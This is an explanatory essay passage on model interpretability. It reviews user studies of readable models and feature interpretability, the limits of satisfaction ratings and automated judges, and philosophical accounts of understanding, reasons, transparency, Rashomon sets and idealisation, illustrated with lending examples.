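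People slowed down most when a rule set introduced a new concept, which is a named combination of conditions used in later rules. Each new concept added about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, compared with about 2 seconds for each extra item in a rule's outcome and about 1 second for each extra line. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, probably because participants had been told to put accuracy before speed.

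People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when a rule spelled out the combination than when it used a name defined elsewhere. Designers who add named concepts to make a model readable may therefore slow its users down. But the names in the experiment were new to everyone, and a radiologist who already knows what "spiculated" means may not need the extra time. Lage and colleagues leave open how familiarity affects the result.

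People took longer to say whether a changed condition would change the result than to work out the original result, and they were less accurate. A rejected applicant who asks "What if I paid off this card?" is asking the harder kind of question, so the lender should calculate the answer instead of expecting the applicant to work it out from the rules.

### Capability and readable features

More capable models do not necessarily have features that people find easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six image models. Two had learned from labelled photographs, and four were *foundation models*, which developers train on broad data for many uses. The team extracted features from each model with sparse autoencoders and showed people images that strongly activated a feature, with the relevant areas highlighted. Some people then clicked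 where they expected the feature to respond in a new image, and others described the feature. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the larger model trained on labels scored 86, while the four foundation models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. The foundation models classified images better, but people understood their features less well. Across the six models, performance on three standard vision tasks did not significantly predict any of the interpretability scores.

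With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship, though several of the estimates were negative. The results do show that choosing a more capable model is not a reliable way to get more readable features. Features that responded to a small area of the image were easier to understand, and the correlation between this property and the scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, was among the most readable of the foundation models.

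Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an earlier kind of test, in which people choose which of two images activates a feature. They replaced the helpful example images with ones that carried almost no information about the feature. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another, perhaps by ruling out the wrong image. The first model had originally scored 83% and the second 80%, but the second exceeded its new baseline by more.

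### Why satisfaction and automated judges are poor substitutes

Asking people whether they understand a model is much easier than testing them, but their answers can be wrong. In the image study, people were most confident when describing features from DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking task. In the first apartment experiment, people said they were more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but they followed both equally closely. The HIVE participants valued explanations that often failed to help them spot wrong answers.

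People can also be satisfied with an explanation for reasons other than understanding it. In the alien experiments, people preferred the rules they could use quickly, but Lage and colleagues point out that finishing sooner also meant earning more per hour.

Language-model judges are popular because they can rate thousands of concepts, far more than people have time to check. But a judge's favourable rating doesn't show that people would recognise a concept, which is why Madsen and colleagues ran their blind study of concept names. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* cites work by Heap and colleagues in which automated ratings of features were sometimes similar for trained and random language models. When the ratings are that similar, they provide no evidence that a feature reflects anything the trained model learned.

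Even Colin and colleagues relied partly on an automated judge, using CLIP, one of the six models in the comparison, to score how well people's descriptions matched the images. They repeated the scoring with six other models and got similar results, which makes a bias towards CLIP less likely, though several models can miss the same things.

A builder can still use a judge to screen concepts if people check a random sample of its decisions. Suppose a judge approves 900 of 1,000 concept names, and people reject 30 of 100 approved names chosen at random. About 270 of the approved names are probably wrong, so the builder should not report that 90% of the concepts passed.

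## Judging whether a readable model gives understanding

A loan officer can predict a model's scores perfectly and still not know whether a refusal is justified or why borrowers default. Philosophers usually expect someone who understands to be able to do more than predict. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) adopts an account in which a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about its causes and can use that information, for instance to work out how things might have gone differently. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and feeling that one understands is not enough.

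### Causes and reasons

Philosophers use "reason" more strictly than engineers do, to mean a consideration that counts for or against doing something. If a clerk types an applicant's income into the wrong box and the model refuses the loan, the typing error caused the refusal but is not a reason to refuse. Philosophers also distinguish *normative* reasons, which actually count in favour of an action, from *motivating* reasons, which the decision-maker treated as counting in favour. An officer who refuses an applicant after mistaking them for a bankrupt person with the same name has a motivating reason but no normative one.

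A scoring table shows which facts changed the score. These facts are at most the model's motivating reasons, and the arithmetic can't show whether they are good reasons. A table that subtracts five points for living in a certain district may be completely faithful to how the model calculates the score, even if living there is no reason to refuse a loan.

In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's outputs by the system's own reasons. They start from the premise that people use these systems because they work so well. A builder can accept a modest version of this view, in which information is a motivating reason if the system uses it to favour one recommendation over another, whether or not the system is aware of anything.

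The main argument for building systems that give reasons is about responsibility. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan, but the loan officer thinks the applicant is a good risk. An officer who sees only the recommendation cannot tell whether it reflects something important they missed or a mistake. If the model counted the applicant's address against them, an officer who follows the recommendation discriminates without being able to know it, and so is hard to blame. The developers may be hard to blame too, if they could not have foreseen the problem. When the recommendation matches the officer's own judgment, it makes no difference to the decision. An unexplained recommendation therefore seems either to be useless or to make it hard to hold anyone responsible.

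Following a model is not arbitrary if it turned out to be right in, say, 80 of the last 100 disagreements. But that track record doesn't show whether a particular refusal depended on an address.

To resolve a disagreement, the officer needs to know whether it is about a fact, such as whether the applicant has a job, or about how that fact should affect the decision. A high income is normally a reason to lend, but not if the applicant's contract ends next month. The end date may not itself be a reason to refuse, but it means the income is no longer a reason to lend.

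Suppose two models each give 2 points for a high income and 2 for good savings, and approve anyone with at least 1 point. If an applicant's contract is about to end, the first model subtracts 2 points, while the second ignores the applicant's income. An applicant with a high income, no savings and an expiring contract gets 0 points from both models, and the explanation "You would have been approved with a longer contract" is true of both. But an applicant with good savings, a low income and an expiring contract gets 0 points from the first model and 2 from the second. The models therefore treat the end date differently, which the explanation does not reveal.

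A builder who wants a lending model to give understanding would write down why each input counts for or against lending, and remove any input that nobody can justify. The display would also distinguish facts that count against the applicant from facts that only cancel something in their favour. The reasons shown must also be the ones that produced the decision. Fleisher points out that a lender that blames a low income when the decision had another cause fails to respect the applicant's right to an explanation.

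### Clear computations and unexplained subjects

The economist Thomas Schelling modelled segregation with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After several rounds the board is segregated, even though the rule requires only 30% of a coin's neighbours to match it. Anyone can work through the whole calculation by hand.

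Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the model nevertheless did not explain why any real city was segregated. It showed how mild preferences could produce segregation without institutional racism. Researchers needed evidence about real people to show that such preferences actually caused segregation. They did not find any until many years later, and it was limited. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*, and argues that it limits understanding far more than opacity does.

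Sullivan supports this by comparing three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first recognises melanoma in photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is linked to cancer, so the network can help them explain why a mole needs a biopsy.

The second, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of over 700,000 people, and its developers tested it on 78 conditions. It had unexpected trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes. The developers suspected this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests was not informative. This suggests that the network's predictions partly reflect doctors' decisions to order tests, and so are less closely linked to the causes of disease.

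The third network guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it identified which was which 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But they noted that the network used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that the network provides no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

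The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but it cannot show that opacity doesn't matter, because all three networks are equally opaque. Critics also reply that the two problems are hard to separate. A network can predict well by using accidental correlations, and people often need to know what it uses before they can judge its link to the world. In the pneumonia case, for example, doctors could question the asthma pattern only after a readable model had displayed it.

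Sullivan accepts that a model gives little understanding if people know only its inputs and outputs, but thinks methods such as saliency maps reveal enough about the rest. This claim about saliency maps is the weakest step in the argument, since some of them hardly change when the network's weights are randomized. In later work, Sullivan stresses the high-level features a model relies on rather than its inner details. That narrows the disagreement, because an additive model or a concept bottleneck without leakage shows such features.

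Gambhir and colleagues also treat readability as a step towards understanding. Physicists can inspect the patterns that parts of an image network detect and still be unable to connect them with any physical quantity. But they have to interpret some part of the model before they can make that connection.

A lender that wants to know why people default should put less effort into shortening the table and more into testing the explanations it suggests. For example, if borrowers whose payments fall due just before payday miss more payments, the lender could move the due date for a random half of them and see whether that half misses fewer.

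### Transparency at three levels

A published formula may also differ from what the computer did. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a system. *Functional transparency* means knowing which algorithm the system follows, *structural transparency* means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and *run transparency* means knowing what happened in a particular run, including the data and hardware used. People can have any one of these without the others.

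Climate models often lack functional transparency because programmers add patches that make the parts work together but have no basis in theory. These patches may change the algorithm in ways nobody has described. In cosmology, scientists compared two standard software packages meant to calculate the same thing and found previously unknown coding errors. Run transparency matters for telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays can corrupt the stored data even if the algorithm and the code are correct.

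A lender can make faulty decisions even if its scoring table is readable. The programmers may have added an undocumented exception, the code may treat a missing income as zero, or the system may load the wrong person's file. Publishing the table would not expose any of these errors. The lender could have a second team write the program independently and compare the two programs' results. It should also save the inputs and software version for each decision so that an auditor can rerun it.

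### Equally accurate models with conflicting accounts

Rudin recalls Breiman's example of two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the usual checks, but they give different pictures of how nature works. Correlated features can easily cause this. Suppose a measure of repayment, $y$, depends equally on income, $x_1$, and savings, $x_2$:

$$y = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + \text{noise}$$

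Income and savings each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the noise has variance 1. A lender that wants a model with only one feature could use $0.95x_1$ or $0.95x_2$. The coefficient is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9$, because each feature also stands in for most of the other. Either model has an expected squared error of

$$1 + 0.5^2(1 - 0.9^2) = 1.0475$$

compared with 1 for the true formula. More data cannot show which of the two is more accurate, because they are exactly equal. Yet savings are irrelevant in one model and income is irrelevant in the other. If the original formula describes causes, someone who raises their savings by one unit improves their expected repayment by 0.5. One model would predict no improvement and the other would predict 0.95.

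The choice of model also affects who gets approved. If the features are normally distributed and the lender approves everyone with an above-average prediction, the two models lead to different decisions for 14% of applicants. A rejected applicant in that group could ask why the lender chose the model that refused them, and the lender could not justify the choice by accuracy. The lender could refer such cases to a person.

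Using both features removes the contradiction but requires enough data. With 100 past borrowers, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.23, so one sample might give coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 and another 0.2 and 0.8. With 10,000 borrowers, the standard error falls to 0.023.

In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in models that predict a car's actions from the objects around it. They trained 100 sets of boosted trees on the same driving scenes, varying only the random choices made in training. The models' performance differed by no more than 2%, but their rankings of which features mattered differed significantly. The same happened with a group of neural networks, and the researchers suggest that the ambiguity is inherent in the problem. However, they ranked the features with Shapley values, so some of the differences may come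 from how credit is divided between correlated features.

Rudin advises against using a single model to learn how the data arose, and recommends methods for measuring variable importance and causes that do not depend on a single model. A lender can still use a single model to make decisions.

#### Several explanations of one network

Even a single network can have more than one explanation. Consider a tiny network that should answer "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, a function that computer scientists call XOR. Its output is the first neuron's value minus twice the second's, and a positive output means "yes":

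| Inputs equal to 1 | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two accounts of the neurons fit every row. In one, the first neuron detects "at least one" whenever it is above 0, the second detects "both", and the output combines them. In the other, the first neuron already detects "exactly one" when its value is 1, and the output copies that answer.

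An intervention can distinguish between the two accounts. Suppose the network receives two 1s, but we set the first neuron to 1, the value it has when only one input is 1. If the output copied the first neuron's answer, it would be "yes". The output is actually $1 - 2 = -1$, which means "no", so the second account is wrong.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that interventions do not always show which algorithm a network uses. Their network, trained to calculate XOR, had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every group of neurons. They tried only two candidate algorithms, and both passed the intervention tests perfectly, each in several different places in the network. Many smaller parts of the network could also calculate XOR by themselves, and each of those parts had several valid interpretations.

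Two explanations of the same event can differ without conflicting if they answer different questions, as a biologist's and a chemist's might. Méloux and colleagues kept the question and the method of simplification the same, so their explanations did conflict. They suggest that an explanation may still be good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. Those who think understanding requires a unique explanation would need stricter tests, or several kinds of test.

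XOR has only four possible inputs, so the result does not show how often this happens in large models. Still, someone who finds a circuit in a language model should look for a rival explanation and for an intervention whose predicted result differs between the two. A scoring table avoids this problem for its own calculation, because the computer follows exactly the steps displayed.

### Concepts without human names

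The most useful variables for a task may not match anything people have a word for. Fleisher expects that even if researchers knew exactly which features of the world a network tracked, many of those features would still seem inscrutable or arbitrary. People understood the features of some stronger image models less well than those of weaker ones, which gives this worry some support.

A builder who insists on familiar concepts may lose accuracy or encourage leakage. Sometimes the builder can teach people a new concept instead. People can't see body mass index, a person's weight divided by the square of their height, just by looking, but doctors have learned to use it. A new variable might deserve a name if people can learn to recognise it in cases they have not seen and it keeps the same meaning in data from other places. If it fails either test, the builder should leave it unnamed and report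 its contribution as part of the residual.

### Simplification and distortion

The world may also be too complicated for any model that a person could follow. Scientists have long dealt with this by using *idealisations*, deliberate falsehoods that make a model more useful. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$:

$$PV = nRT$$

Here $n$ is the amount of gas and $R$ is a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract each other. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, it gives a pressure about 0.4% higher than the van der Waals equation, which allows for both effects. In half a litre, it gives a pressure about 25% higher.

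Fleisher uses such cases to defend post-hoc explanations against critics such as Rudin. Fleisher accepts that these explanations misrepresent the original model, but replies that good scientific models also misrepresent what they describe. For instance, biologists explain why vampire bats share food by treating the bats as an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are false, but they remove complications that would hide the long-term benefit of returning favours.

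Fleisher describes three signs that a falsehood is a useful idealisation rather than just a mistake: it makes the model simpler, it marks what makes no important difference, or it isolates a pattern people care about. None of these is enough unless the model also predicts well. Fleisher argues that LIME can show all three signs. When it greys out most of a photograph, for example, it marks those areas as unimportant to the classifier.

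The comparison has a weakness, because physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, while an applicant who sees a short list of important factors usually doesn't know that an omitted one could matter if it changed a lot. Fleisher acknowledges that different methods often disagree about which features matter most, and argues only that nothing in principle prevents them from giving real understanding.

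In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) agrees that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, but also looks at simplifications that went wrong. In 2021, a Dutch health institute modelled nitrogen pollution and, to save computation, assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. *SIDEs* reports that the institute later dropped the assumption because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. The simplification had distorted the answer to a question people wanted the model to settle.

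The same test applies to models that are readable from the start. A scoring table shows exactly how a score is calculated, but it gives a simplified picture of borrowers. It might subtract the same number of points for every change of address, whether the person moved for a better job or was evicted. That may be accurate enough for deciding loans, but it could badly mislead a charity trying to learn whether helping people stay in their homes would prevent defaults. A builder should therefore state what the model leaves out, where it has been inaccurate, and which questions it cannot answer.
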